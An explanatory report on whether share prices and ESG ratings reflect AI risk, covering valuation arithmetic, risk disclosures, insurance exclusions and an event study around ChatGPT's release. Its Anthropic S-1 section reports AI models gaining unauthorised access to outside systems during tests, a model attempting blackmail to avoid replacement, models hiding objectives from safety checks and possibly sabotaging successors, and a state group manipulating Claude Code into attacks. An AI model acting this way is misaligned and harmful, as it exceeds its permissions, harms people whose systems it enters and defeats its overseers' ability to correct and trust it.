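# AI risk in investment analysis: whether markets under-price it and how ESG ratings should treat it, including the risk of a technological singularity

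## Defining an under-priced AI risk

Investment analysts estimate what companies are worth and what could make them worth less, which in recent years has come to include artificial intelligence. A hiring program may reject older applicants, a data centre may strain a town's water supply, and a very capable model may help someone build a weapon. Some investors argue that share prices, company valuations and sustainability ratings leave out much of this danger. If so, some shares cost more than they should, and some funds sold as sustainable hold companies whose products put people at risk. Whether the argument is right depends first on what "under-priced" means, and the people who make it use the word for quite different complaints.

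### What a share price can leave out

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. In the simplest valuation, an analyst divides the cash the company will probably earn each year by a discount rate, the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking risk. At a discount rate of 8%, a company that earns 100 a year forever is worth 100/0.08, or 1,250.

Now suppose the company relies on an AI system, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a failure that permanently destroys 40% of the company's value through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. On average, the owners lose 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4%, of the value every year. They still want an 8% return, so the 100 of earnings has to cover both the return and the average loss. If V is the company's value, then 100 = 0.08V + 0.004V, which gives a value of about 1,190. (This assumes the failure can happen more than once, each time destroying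 40% of the remaining value. If it can happen only once, the value is about 1,194.) The risk should therefore lower the price by about 60, a little under 5%.

An AI risk is under-priced when a share trades for more than a correct account of the risk would justify, so an under-priced risk means an over-priced share. The simplest cause is that investors underestimate the expected loss. If they put the chance of failure at 0.2% a year when it is really 1%, they will pay 100/0.0808, about 1,238, and overpay by 47.

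Investors can also estimate the odds correctly and still pay too much. The value of 1,190 accounts only for the average loss. A failure that tends to happen when an investor's other holdings are falling does more harm than one that causes the same loss at another time, so investors normally demand a risk premium, an extra return, for bearing it. If the right premium here is half a percentage point, the value drops to 100/0.089, or about 1,124, and an investor who demands no premium overpays by about 67.

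Not every AI harm should carry a risk premium, though. In standard theory, an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies has no reason to demand extra return for the chance that one of them is fined over privacy, because the fine would hardly affect the portfolio. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) concludes that an AI risk can earn a premium only if it comes from a factor common to many companies and that factor changes companies' expected cash flows or the return investors require.

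*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) includes a risk premium for AI accidents at a single company. In simplified notation, its formula for a company's value is (π − pL)/(r + λ), where π is the normal cash flow, p the chance of an AI accident, L the loss if it happens, r the ordinary discount rate and λ the extra return for tail risk, the risk of a rare, very large loss. (The average loss is in the numerator because L is a sum of money. In the worked example it was in the denominator because it was a share of the company's value.) The chance p rises with the company's use of AI, multiplied by the square of its shortfall in managing social risks such as privacy and product safety. Because the shortfall is squared, improving management from the worst possible level to the midpoint of the scale removes three quarters of the danger that AI adds, and improving it from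 there to perfect removes the last quarter. The premium λ rises with p and with the square of the loss. Poor management therefore lowers a company's value by both reducing its expected cash flow and raising its discount rate.

The disagreement is over whether λ should include accidents that affect only one company. Ceccarelli and Wang's investor dislikes the volatility and lopsided losses that each company's accidents add to a portfolio. That is plausible for someone with a few holdings, but less so for an index fund with thousands, because the risk one company adds shrinks with its weight in the fund. So a missing premium is not, on its own, evidence that investors have made a mistake.

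A price can also leave out a harm without any investor being wrong. Suppose the same failure does 10,000 of damage to people outside the company, who cannot recover their losses. At 1% a year, the expected damage is 100 a year, as much as the company earns. The price stays at 1,190, which is correct because the owners never pay for the damage. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than its cause an externality. Nobody who buys the share is overpaying, and nobody could expect to profit by betting against it, though someone who says that the market under-prices this risk may have a serious complaint about the harm.

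Making the company liable would close only part of the gap, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If courts charged the company the full 10,000, it would go bankrupt, so the failure would now cost the owners everything and the company's value would be 100/0.09, about 1,111. The price would fall by 79, and the victims would still not recover most of their money.

The gap is widest where the harm could reach everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety research, even under its model's more cautious assumptions. The results depend heavily on how risk-averse people are. The finding concerns society's spending and doesn't imply that any company's share price is wrong.

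External costs reach share prices once companies have to bear them. Abrams, who heads work on social and governance issues at the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a network of investors, gives the example of Workday, which sells personnel software. In May 2025 a US federal court certified a nationwide collective action by job applicants over 40, who allege that Workday's AI screening tools disadvantaged them. The court indicated that vendors of such tools, as well as the employers who use them, may be directly liable.

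Something similar is happening to data centres. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) reports that more than 500 US municipalities have blocked or curbed new ones, and that New York State has imposed a one-year pause. *The AI Boom Is Becoming an ESG Test* (Bourgade, 2026) urges investors to work out how AI's demand for power and water affects profit margins and capital spending. An analyst who sees such a shift coming before other investors do can make an ordinary claim of mispricing, which is that the others expect too small a loss.

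### Financial and impact materiality

ESG analysis is the study of a company's environmental, social and governance risks by or for investors. Investors receive much of this analysis as an ESG rating, a grade that a rating firm gives a company for how it manages those risks, usually relative to its industry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) defines ESG ratings more broadly, as any opinion or score on a company's ESG profile, its exposure to ESG risks or its impact, provided that the score rests on an established method and a defined ranking system.

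Exposure and impact correspond to two kinds of materiality. An issue is financially material if it could affect the company's value. It is impact-material if the company significantly affects people or the environment through it, regardless of the effect on the company's value. In the worked example, the 60 reduction in price is financially material. The 10,000 of damage to outsiders is impact-material, and an analyst who considers only financial materiality will leave it out. EU law encourages rating firms to address both kinds and lets them choose their own methods, but firms are expected to disclose which kind a rating covers.

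MSCI, whose ratings institutional investors use widely, applies the financial test. Its *Sustainability and Climate Symbols & Definitions* (2026) describes its grades, from AAA down to CCC, as opinions on how well a company manages ESG issues that may bring it financial losses or benefits, compared with industry peers worldwide. Harm to outsiders affects the grades indirectly, through public controversies, which MSCI grades by the alleged damage to society or the environment. A company directly involved in an ongoing "Very Severe" controversy cannot hold an AAA. Because that rule applies only after someone has alleged harm, a 1% chance of a future failure would not trigger it.

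The complaint that ESG ratings omit AI risk therefore needs the same care as the complaint about prices. A rating firm that sets out to measure financial risk makes an error if it misses a likely loss, but not if it leaves out damage that the company will never pay for. A critic who objects to the second omission disagrees with the purpose of the rating.

### Present-day harms, frontier AI risk and bubble risk

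"AI risk" is a loose term. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Shen uses to sort news stories, catalogues 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists in seven domains, ranging from discrimination to failures of AI systems. A coarser division is most useful to investors.

Present-day AI harms come from systems already in use and include discrimination, privacy breaches, job loss, and the consumption of power and water. They result in court cases, fines and planning refusals, so an analyst can begin to estimate how often they happen and what they cost. Investors also focus on them. *Two thirds of investors flag AI boom as biggest ESG risk* (Investment Week, 2026) reports a Capital Group study in which two thirds of institutional investors and intermediaries named the environmental consequences of the AI boom as the most significant ESG risk of the near future.

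Frontier AI risk is the risk that the most capable AI models escape control or help cause a catastrophe. It centres on frontier developers, the companies that build those models. No such catastrophe has happened, so analysts have no past losses to average, and some treat the risk as a separate category that no price reflects.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A technological singularity is a sudden, self-reinforcing leap in technology after which past trends no longer guide forecasts, though some finance papers use the term more narrowly for a one-off jump in AI productivity. Neither term implies disaster. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes transformative AI as a technology that could speed up economic growth enormously or, if its goals conflict with human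 values, threaten human extinction.

An AI investment bubble is a more familiar financial risk. Companies and their lenders spend heavily on AI, the profits fall short, and the shares drop. This can happen without anyone suffering discrimination or losing control of a model. Bubble risk and frontier AI risk even depend on opposite outcomes, since a bubble bursts if AI earns less than investors hoped, whereas the worst frontier scenarios require AI to become extremely capable.

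High prices alone do not show which of these risks investors have in mind. The S&P 500's price-dividend ratio has reached historically high levels, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite has pulled further ahead of the wider market since 2023. These prices could reflect a bubble, but *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) proposes that part of the premium comes from people buying AI shares as partial insurance against AI displacing them, and that the chance of extinction makes this insurance less valuable. A "high risk" label can also combine doubts about a company's finances with doubts about the safety of its models, which call for different evidence. As Anthropic, a frontier developer, headed towards its initial public offering, investors flagged ESG risks in both its business model and its financials, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled 'high risk' as investors' concerns rise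 pre-IPO*.

Existing studies cover only some AI risks, and their results cannot safely be applied to others. Ceccarelli and Wang exclude technology firms in order to study companies that adopt AI, so their results cannot show whether investors price the dangers of building it. Shen's news archive yields usable measures for four of the seven domains, but not for AI safety and system failures, the domain nearest to frontier AI risk. Even a clear finding that investors price misinformation or privacy risk would not show whether they price the risk of catastrophe.

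Under-pricing is even harder to identify for catastrophic risks, because nobody knows their true odds. In a companion essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow and colleagues argue that expectations of transformative AI should push up long-term interest rates, and observe that rates were low. They suggest that either transformative AI is probably decades away and investors know it, or investors are badly wrong about how soon it will come. Whenever a price appears to ignore a risk, both explanations are possible, and choosing between them requires an estimate of the risk from outside the market.

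### The argument among fund managers in 2023

Fund managers began making the argument publicly in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sustainable funds had particular reason for concern because they had bought technology shares as a low-carbon, high-return bet. Naik and Kishan (2023) reported in *ESG fund managers who bet big on tech are worried about blowback* that funds with an explicit ESG objective held more technology than any other sector.

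Marcel Stotzel, a portfolio manager at Fidelity International, said he feared an "AI blowback", in which something unexpected sets off a meaningful fall in the market. He worried more about the technology giants than about start-ups, because the giants could do the most damage. Fidelity and other fund managers were already talking to companies behind technologies such as self-learning fighter jets about a "kill switch" for AI systems that went rogue. Fidelity wrote in *Rise of artificial intelligence underlines role of ESG analysis* that investors had arguably "yet to fully appreciate" the dangers AI poses to their portfolios. It suggested asking companies how many of their AI staff work on safety and how much authority those people have.

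Stotzel's fear implies that investors should charge a premium for AI risk, because diversification cannot remove a shock that pulls down the whole market. But Fidelity gave no probability or size of loss, and without them nobody can work out how far any price is wrong. Crystal Geng, an ESG analyst at BNP Paribas Asset Management in Hong Kong, acknowledged the problem to Naik and Kishan: "We don't have tools or methodology to quantify the risk." Geng had been asking companies how many jobs they might cut because of technologies like ChatGPT, and had not found one that could give a useful number. Even a useful number would mostly have measured harm to workers, which could grow while the fair price of a company's shares rose, because job cuts can raise profits.

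AI has since become a standard topic of stewardship, in which investors use dialogue, votes and other rights to influence the companies they own. Abrams lists published approaches from Norges Bank Investment Management, Railpen, Nuveen, TD Asset Management and Scottish Widows. Several of these investors call on boards to show how they oversee AI.

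## Reading company filings for AI risk

Geng asked companies for figures and got none that helped. Companies listed in the United States also have to describe their risks in public filings, and shareholders can sue them for leaving out something important. These filings show what investors could have known when they set a price, but they are a much weaker guide to how likely any danger is.

### What US companies must disclose

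A company with shares on a US exchange files an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. A company listing for the first time files a registration statement, the S-1, which contains the prospectus for potential buyers of the new shares. Both documents have a "Risk Factors" section, where the company must describe the material factors that make its securities risky and explain how each one affects it. Smaller companies may leave this section out of their 10-Ks.

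"Material" means roughly what financial materiality means in ESG ratings. US courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably think the information important. In the last section's worked example, the company would have to warn of a failure that could destroy 40% of its value. It could leave out the 10,000 of damage to outsiders, unless that damage might cost it money through lawsuits or lost customers.

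The company does not have to give a probability. If it writes that its AI systems "may fail and harm our business", the sentence is equally true at a 0.2% chance of failure and at 1%, though the difference was worth 47 in the example. The threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to add a warning when in doubt, because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk that later comes true but have hardly any case over a warning about something that never happens. A new risk factor may therefore mean that the company has found a danger, or only that its lawyers saw a similar warning in a competitor's filing.

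The law does a little to discourage vague risk disclosure. Rules that the SEC adopted in 2020 require companies to put risks that could apply to any company under a separate heading at the end of their risk factors, and to add a short summary if the risk factors run past 15 pages. In 2023, a federal appeals court also let investors sue Facebook because it had described misuse of user data as a possibility when it had already happened. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question. So an analyst should check whether a company writes that its AI "could" do something or that it already has.

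### What the 10-Ks contain

The broadest count comes from Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* They searched the 10-Ks for reporting years 2020 to 2024, more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The search returned about 110,000 matches. They read a random 385 and found two unrelated to AI. They did not test how many relevant passages the search missed, so their totals are probably slightly low.

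The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in the 2020 filings to 43% in the 2024 filings, and nearly all of the increase came after 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The share that mentioned AI in their business descriptions grew more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. In 2024, 26% of all companies named AI as a risk without presenting it as part of their business, which is six in ten of those that named the risk. Some of them have a real exposure, because criminals can use AI against a company that uses none itself. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, expected cyberattacks to speed up as attackers adopted AI tools.

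The researchers then hand-labelled 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI risk for the first time without mentioning AI in their business sections. Legal risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, took up the most space. Competitive risks came next, mainly the risk of spending too little or too much on AI. Companies wrote less about harm to society, and what they did write was usually about misuse by outsiders or breaches of privacy and security. The large technology companies tended to blame third parties for such harms and seldom acknowledged their own role.

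None of the 50 companies disclosed risks from AI's environmental harm, job losses or dangerous capabilities. The sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so even companies at the centre of AI development left frontier AI risk out of their risk factors as late as the 2024 filings. These 10-Ks contained a good deal of information about regulation but almost none about catastrophic risk.

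Boilerplate, stock wording that could appear in any company's filing, was common in all three groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not measure how common it was, so their work supports the claim that many entries are generic but not a specific percentage. Their sample of 50 was also small.

The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. The index includes only the largest companies, so the 72% is not comparable with the earlier series that ended at 43%.

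An investor learns less from each mention of AI risk as more companies include one. To use invented figures, suppose that one software company in ten has an AI exposure that seriously threatens its value, and that 95% of those companies mention AI risk, as do 75% of the others. (In the actual 2024 filings, more than three quarters of software companies mentioned it.) An analyst who sees a mention should then raise the estimated chance of a serious exposure only from 10% to about 12%. If 30% of the exposed companies and only 3% of the others give a detailed account of a particular failure, seeing one should raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%. The example shows why an analyst should look for detailed accounts and ignore mentions without such detail.

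### Enforcement over AI claims

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, which former SEC chair Gary Gensler called "AI-washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which sells technology to restaurants. Presto had claimed that its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, but most orders still needed human help. That April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that contractors had manually completed purchases that Nate said its AI made.

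These cases make companies careful about boasting but do little to make their warnings more exact. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the cases may explain why more companies now list AI as a risk than describe it as part of their business. Shareholders have also begun to sue companies for saying too little about the risks of their own AI, which gives lawyers another reason to add warnings. SEC staff asked in 2024 for risk factors specific to each company. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. After the SEC issued guidance, companies wrote more about cyber risk, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of disclosure improved. In 2023 the SEC moved on to binding rules about governance and risk management.

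### Anthropic's S-1

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the S-1 for its share listing, the fullest account of AI risk that any company has given investors. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse the systems, weaponize them or let them act with little supervision. It said people inside the company share the concern and promised to work against such risks, but cautioned that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). That clause could apply to any risk at any company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's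 chief executive, has been more precise elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

The company was more concrete about misuse. According to NDTV Profit, it described a September 2025 incident in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. It also admitted that attackers may get around its safeguards, and that how well it checks customers' identities depends on how they get access.

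Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. The company said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

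The same part of the filing shows why it matters whether a company says something "could" happen or "has" happened. Mills reported that, by Anthropic's account, AI models including its own have already behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* described the warning as one about future systems. The behaviour had already occurred in tests Anthropic published in 2025, in which its Claude Opus 4 model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced.

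The most unusual warnings concern self-improvement. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that a model that misbehaves in that work could plant flaws in the next model that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic also said that its models have become better at hiding their objectives from some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline". The company is therefore warning investors that its own evidence of safety may get worse.

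Self-improvement is also a large part of what investors are paying for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it is the core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. An analyst therefore cannot assume less risk without also assuming less growth, since both depend on how much work the company hands to its models.

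Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that opposition to data centres could raise its costs or slow its access to power, and that hotter weather could increase the water and electricity needed for cooling. Such opposition is already disrupting AI projects. A month earlier, as Raimonde reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, Oracle had invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a company's control, after opposition and regulatory setbacks held up power for a New Mexico data centre meant to serve OpenAI. Anthropic also warned that some funds may refuse to buy its shares if they find its ESG policies inadequate. It said that customers could sue it over harm done by its AI agents, even if those customers had set up and supervised the agents, and that the liability limits in its terms of use may not hold up after a serious accident.

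Much of the rest covers ordinary commercial risks. Five customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company has committed $125 billion to data-centre leases, though many customers can cut their usage quickly. These figures concern bubble risk and are easier to include in a valuation than anything Anthropic wrote about catastrophe.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry, even if Anthropic's own models played no part. If that is right, an investor cannot avoid the risk by spreading money across several AI developers. Shen's condition for a premium, that many companies share a common factor, would probably hold for these developers.

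Critics found the long list incomplete. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing counts what AI could cost shareholders and ignores the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he keeps, built with the charity Oxfam. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover such harms. His objection is fair as a comment on what investors and the public need to know, but an S-1 covers financially material risks, and Anthropic did not break its rules by leaving these harms out. Mowshowitz's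 objection is more damaging for an investor, because an existential catastrophe would destroy the shares too.

### SpaceX's shorter list

SpaceX also builds advanced AI, because it owns xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. It filed an S-1 on 20 May 2026. The risk factors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) start on page 26 and end by page 64, so Anthropic's section is about two and a half times as long. Raimonde found no mention of climate change in the SpaceX filing, though the company later added a mention of water scarcity.

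SpaceX is not necessarily the safer company. It launches rockets as well as training AI models, and a longer list may only reflect a more cautious legal team or a company that wants to be known for its candour. SpaceX also gave investors more useful information about its legal costs than Anthropic did about catastrophe. Eastern Eye's *SpaceX IPO ahead; Elon Musk all set to turn trillionaire* reported that SpaceX expected to spend more than $500 million on lawsuits and legal claims. Some of the plaintiffs allege that people used Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of real women and girls.

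An analyst can put that number straight into a valuation. SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion when it listed, so $500 million is roughly 0.03% of its value. The harm to the victims may be grave, but the disclosed cost hardly moves the share price. Companies tend to disclose figures for lawsuits because US accounting rules require them to record a loss once it is probable and they can estimate it. An analyst looking for numbers should therefore read the notes on litigation in the financial statements as well as the risk factors.

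### What insurers exclude

Analysts can check a company's account of a risk in its filings against the price of insuring it, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. If an insurer charges 15,000 a year to cover a possible loss of 1 million, it presumably thinks the yearly chance of that loss is below 1.5%.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers adopt, released generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies from January 2026.

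An AI exclusion in an insurance policy contains no estimate, so it does not show that a loss is likely. The insurer may lack past claims data, or may want to sell AI cover separately. It may also fear that many customers will claim at once. Suppose it insures 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a 1 million loss. If the failures are unrelated, it pays about 100 million a year and almost never more than 130 million. If all 10,000 companies rely on the same AI model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 10 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but few insurers could survive paying 10 billion in one year.

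An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one faulty AI system. Anthropic similarly warned investors that after a catastrophic incident, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the damage.

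Insurers price narrower AI failures. Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI models since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from faulty AI tools. An insurer can test how often a chatbot gives wrong answers but has no comparable way to test for a catastrophe.

If a company's insurance policy excludes AI, the company bears the whole loss from an AI-related claim. An analyst who had assumed that insurance would pay half the cost of a discrimination lawsuit over an AI system should then double the loss in the valuation. Companies rarely volunteer the wording of their policies, so analysts have reason to ask whether the last renewal added an AI exclusion.

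### Telling an informative disclosure from boilerplate

An analyst can sort risk factors with five questions. The answers show which passages could change an estimate, but they do not give a probability.

1. **Does the company name a system?** Anthropic named Claude Code as the tool that the hackers manipulated. A reader can find out who uses the product and how much revenue it earns.

2. **Does it explain the mechanism?** Anthropic described how a misbehaving model could damage its successors: the model writes code and does safety research, and its errors pass into training. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another case, in which the company discovers a capability only after release and must withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". That passage connects a technical event to a cost.

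3. **Does it give a size?** SpaceX's $500 million is a size in money. Anthropic's figure of about 30 targets measures the scale of an attack but leaves the cost unknown.

4. **Does it describe a mitigation and its limits?** Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote in its 10-K that it must invest in testing AI for security, accuracy and bias, and that the expense could reduce its profit margins. A promise to "use AI responsibly" would not count.

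5. **Has the text changed since the last filing?** SpaceX's added warning about water scarcity is a change that a reader can date. For a company that is already listed, the simplest method is to compare this year's risk factors with last year's, sentence by sentence, and to check the quarterly reports, where companies must disclose material changes.

A passage on AI in Meta's 10-K for 2024 clearly fails these tests. The company warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and said it could give no assurance that AI would benefit its business. It named no system and did not explain how harm could occur, how large it could be or what the company was doing to reduce it. Any company that uses AI could copy the passage unchanged. The account of the Claude Code attack, by contrast, meets the first, second and fourth tests and part of the third.

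Analysts also need to ask about environmental risks. Blaine Townsend of Bailard, a wealth management firm, told Raimonde that the firm checks whether an AI company addresses its energy demand, water use and placement of data centres in already polluted communities.

The procedure can punish honesty, which is a serious weakness. An analyst who marks down every company that reports an incident will favour those that test less or keep quiet. Anthropic warned investors that opponents may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. An analyst can make better use of a detailed disclosure by treating it as information about the whole industry and asking competitors whether any of their models have also entered an outside system during testing, and how they would know.

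Anthropic's first 10-K, due in 2027, will make the fifth test possible for the first time. The sentence to check is the one about measuring its models' behaviour, where "may decline" could change to "has declined" or disappear.

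## Testing share prices for AI risk

A company can warn about AI in its filings without its share price falling. To find out whether investors take AI risk into account, researchers look for dates when investors learned something new about AI and check which shares fell. This method is called an event study, and one such study provides the most direct evidence that share prices reflect AI risk.

### How an event study works

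Shares move every day for reasons unrelated to the event, so the researcher estimates what each share would have earned without it. The usual formula for this normal return is α + βR, where R is the market's return that day, β (beta) measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is the share's average drift when the market is flat. The researcher estimates α and β from earlier prices, typically about a year's worth, ending some weeks before the event. Suppose a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. If the market falls 1% on the day of the news, the formula predicts a 1.2% fall in the share. If the share actually falls 3%, its abnormal return is −1.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

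One company's result means little because share prices are noisy. A share that typically moves 1.8% a day will typically move about 6% over 11 trading days with no news at all. Researchers therefore average over many companies and compare those that the news should affect with those that it should not. But averaging removes noise only if the shares move independently. When every company has the same event date, a change in interest rates that week can move hundreds of similar shares together, and a careless researcher will attribute the movement to the news.

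### The test around ChatGPT's release

Ceccarelli and Wang chose 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, for their test. They argue that investors learned AI was both more productive and more dangerous to the companies that use it than they had thought. It is difficult to separate the effect of the danger on share prices from the effect of the productivity.

Their model, outlined in the first section, does this through the quality of management. Written out, the chance of an accident at a company is

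p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)²

where p₀ is the chance of an accident that has nothing to do with AI, z is the company's use of AI on a scale from 0 to 1, s is how well it manages social risks on the same scale, and η is how dangerous AI is in badly managed hands. To use invented numbers, let p₀ be 0.5% and η be 2%. A heavy user of AI (z = 1) with poor management (s = 0.2) has a 1.78% chance of an accident. Better management (s = 0.8) would cut that to 0.58%. For a light user (z = 0.2), the same improvement only cuts the chance from 0.76% to 0.52%. The expected loss in an accident also grows as management gets worse.

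In the model, ChatGPT's release raised investors' estimates of η and of the loss. Shares in badly managed companies should therefore have underperformed, especially among heavy users of AI. The productivity gain depends on z and not on s, so it cannot explain a gap between two companies that use AI equally.

Nobody can observe s directly, so Ceccarelli and Wang used the ESG scores that MSCI had given companies before the release. For z they combined three measures: the growth since 2010 in the share of staff with AI skills, the share of staff tasks that generative AI could do, and the company's stock of data. They counted the 17% of companies that were above the median on all three as highly exposed.

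The main sample had about 1,830 US companies outside the technology sector. Over 12 trading days, starting the day before the release, the fifth of companies with the lowest ESG scores had an average cumulative abnormal return of −2.9%, and the fifth with the highest scores had +1.0%. After adjustments for industry, size, debt and other features, the lowest fifth trailed the middle fifth by 2.3 percentage points, and the other fifths did not differ detectably from the middle. This fits the model's squared term, which concentrates the danger in the worst-managed companies. Companies in the lowest fifth that were highly exposed to AI did a further 4.8 points worse, while the ESG score made no detectable difference among less exposed companies.

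Of the three pillars of an ESG score, only the social one, which covers areas such as data privacy, product safety and staff, predicted the returns. Ceccarelli and Wang then tested 15 narrower scores. Companies with a privacy and data security score one standard deviation lower had returns 2.2 percentage points lower. With 15 tests, one will often look significant by chance, but chance rarely produces a t-statistic as high as the 4.6 found here (the usual threshold is 2). However, MSCI scored only 576 of the companies on privacy.

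Option prices moved the same way. A put option insures its holder against a fall in a share's price by giving the right to sell at a fixed price. If that fixed price is far below today's, the put pays out only after a crash. Around ChatGPT's release, crash protection became more expensive relative to ordinary protection for companies with low ESG scores, and the social pillar again drove the change. Over the following three months, analysts' earnings forecasts for these companies changed no differently from those for other companies, whether for the next year, five years ahead or the long term. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of a crash, and did not expect lower profits.

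### Weighing the ChatGPT result

The tests do not fully support that conclusion about the risk premium. Analysts usually forecast the most likely outcome. If a company will earn 100 unless an accident happens, and the chance of an accident rises from 0.2% to 1%, the most likely outcome is still 100, so the analyst has no reason to change the forecast. Unchanged forecasts are good evidence that ESG scores were not simply picking out the companies with the most to gain from AI, but they do not show that investors kept the same estimate of p. Crash protection also becomes more expensive when a crash is more likely, even if investors dislike crashes no more than before.

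If AI caused the extra cost of protection in the options data, that cost should have been highest for badly managed companies that use a lot of AI, but Ceccarelli and Wang found no significant sign of this. They attribute the result to a smaller sample and noisier measures, which is reasonable, but the link between AI and more expensive protection remains unproven.

The two-week window also included interest-rate news, to which companies with poor ESG scores may well react differently. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, US Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell signalled that interest-rate rises could slow, and the S&P 500 jumped by about 3%. The window closed on 14 December, the day the Fed raised rates again. Over the first three days, the link between ESG scores and returns was too weak to distinguish from zero, and it strengthened as the window grew. Investors may have needed time to see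 what ChatGPT meant, or other news may have accumulated.

I find it hard, all the same, to explain the whole pattern with interest rates.

ESG scores mattered only among companies with high AI exposure, and an explanation based on interest rates would have to account for this. The result held when Ceccarelli and Wang repeated the test with a method designed for events that hit many similar companies at once, and again when they used S&P Global's ESG scores. With Sustainalytics' scores, the result was indistinguishable from chance until they corrected for noise in the ratings.

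ESG scores could still reflect something else, such as generally careful management. In one check, companies with a score one standard deviation higher in October 2022 were about one percentage point less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in the next two years. So the scores seem related to how accident-prone a company is, though a data breach need not involve AI.

The study mainly covers companies that use AI rather than those that build it. Its sample excludes companies classed as information businesses or as professional, scientific and technical services, which removes Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Chipmakers such as Nvidia probably remain, because they are officially classed as manufacturers.

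Even a flawless event study could not settle whether markets under-price AI risk, because it measures changes in price rather than the gap between price and value. The company in the first section has a true chance of failure of 1% a year. If investors had ignored the risk and then estimated it at 0.2%, the price would drop from 1,250 to about 1,238. A researcher would correctly report that the market had priced the risk, but the share would still be overpriced by 47.

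### The 55% return and Altman's removal

If investors demand a premium for the risk of AI accidents, shares in badly managed companies that use a lot of AI should return more than others in years without bad news. Ceccarelli and Wang tested this with 211 companies highly exposed to AI. From January 2023 to December 2024, their portfolio held the fifth with the lowest ESG scores and bet against the fifth with the highest. It gained about 55%, while the same strategy among less exposed companies gained about 16%, most of it after the November 2024 presidential election. After allowing for standard risk factors, the first portfolio returned about 0.08% a day, or roughly 20% a year, and the second portfolio's return was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

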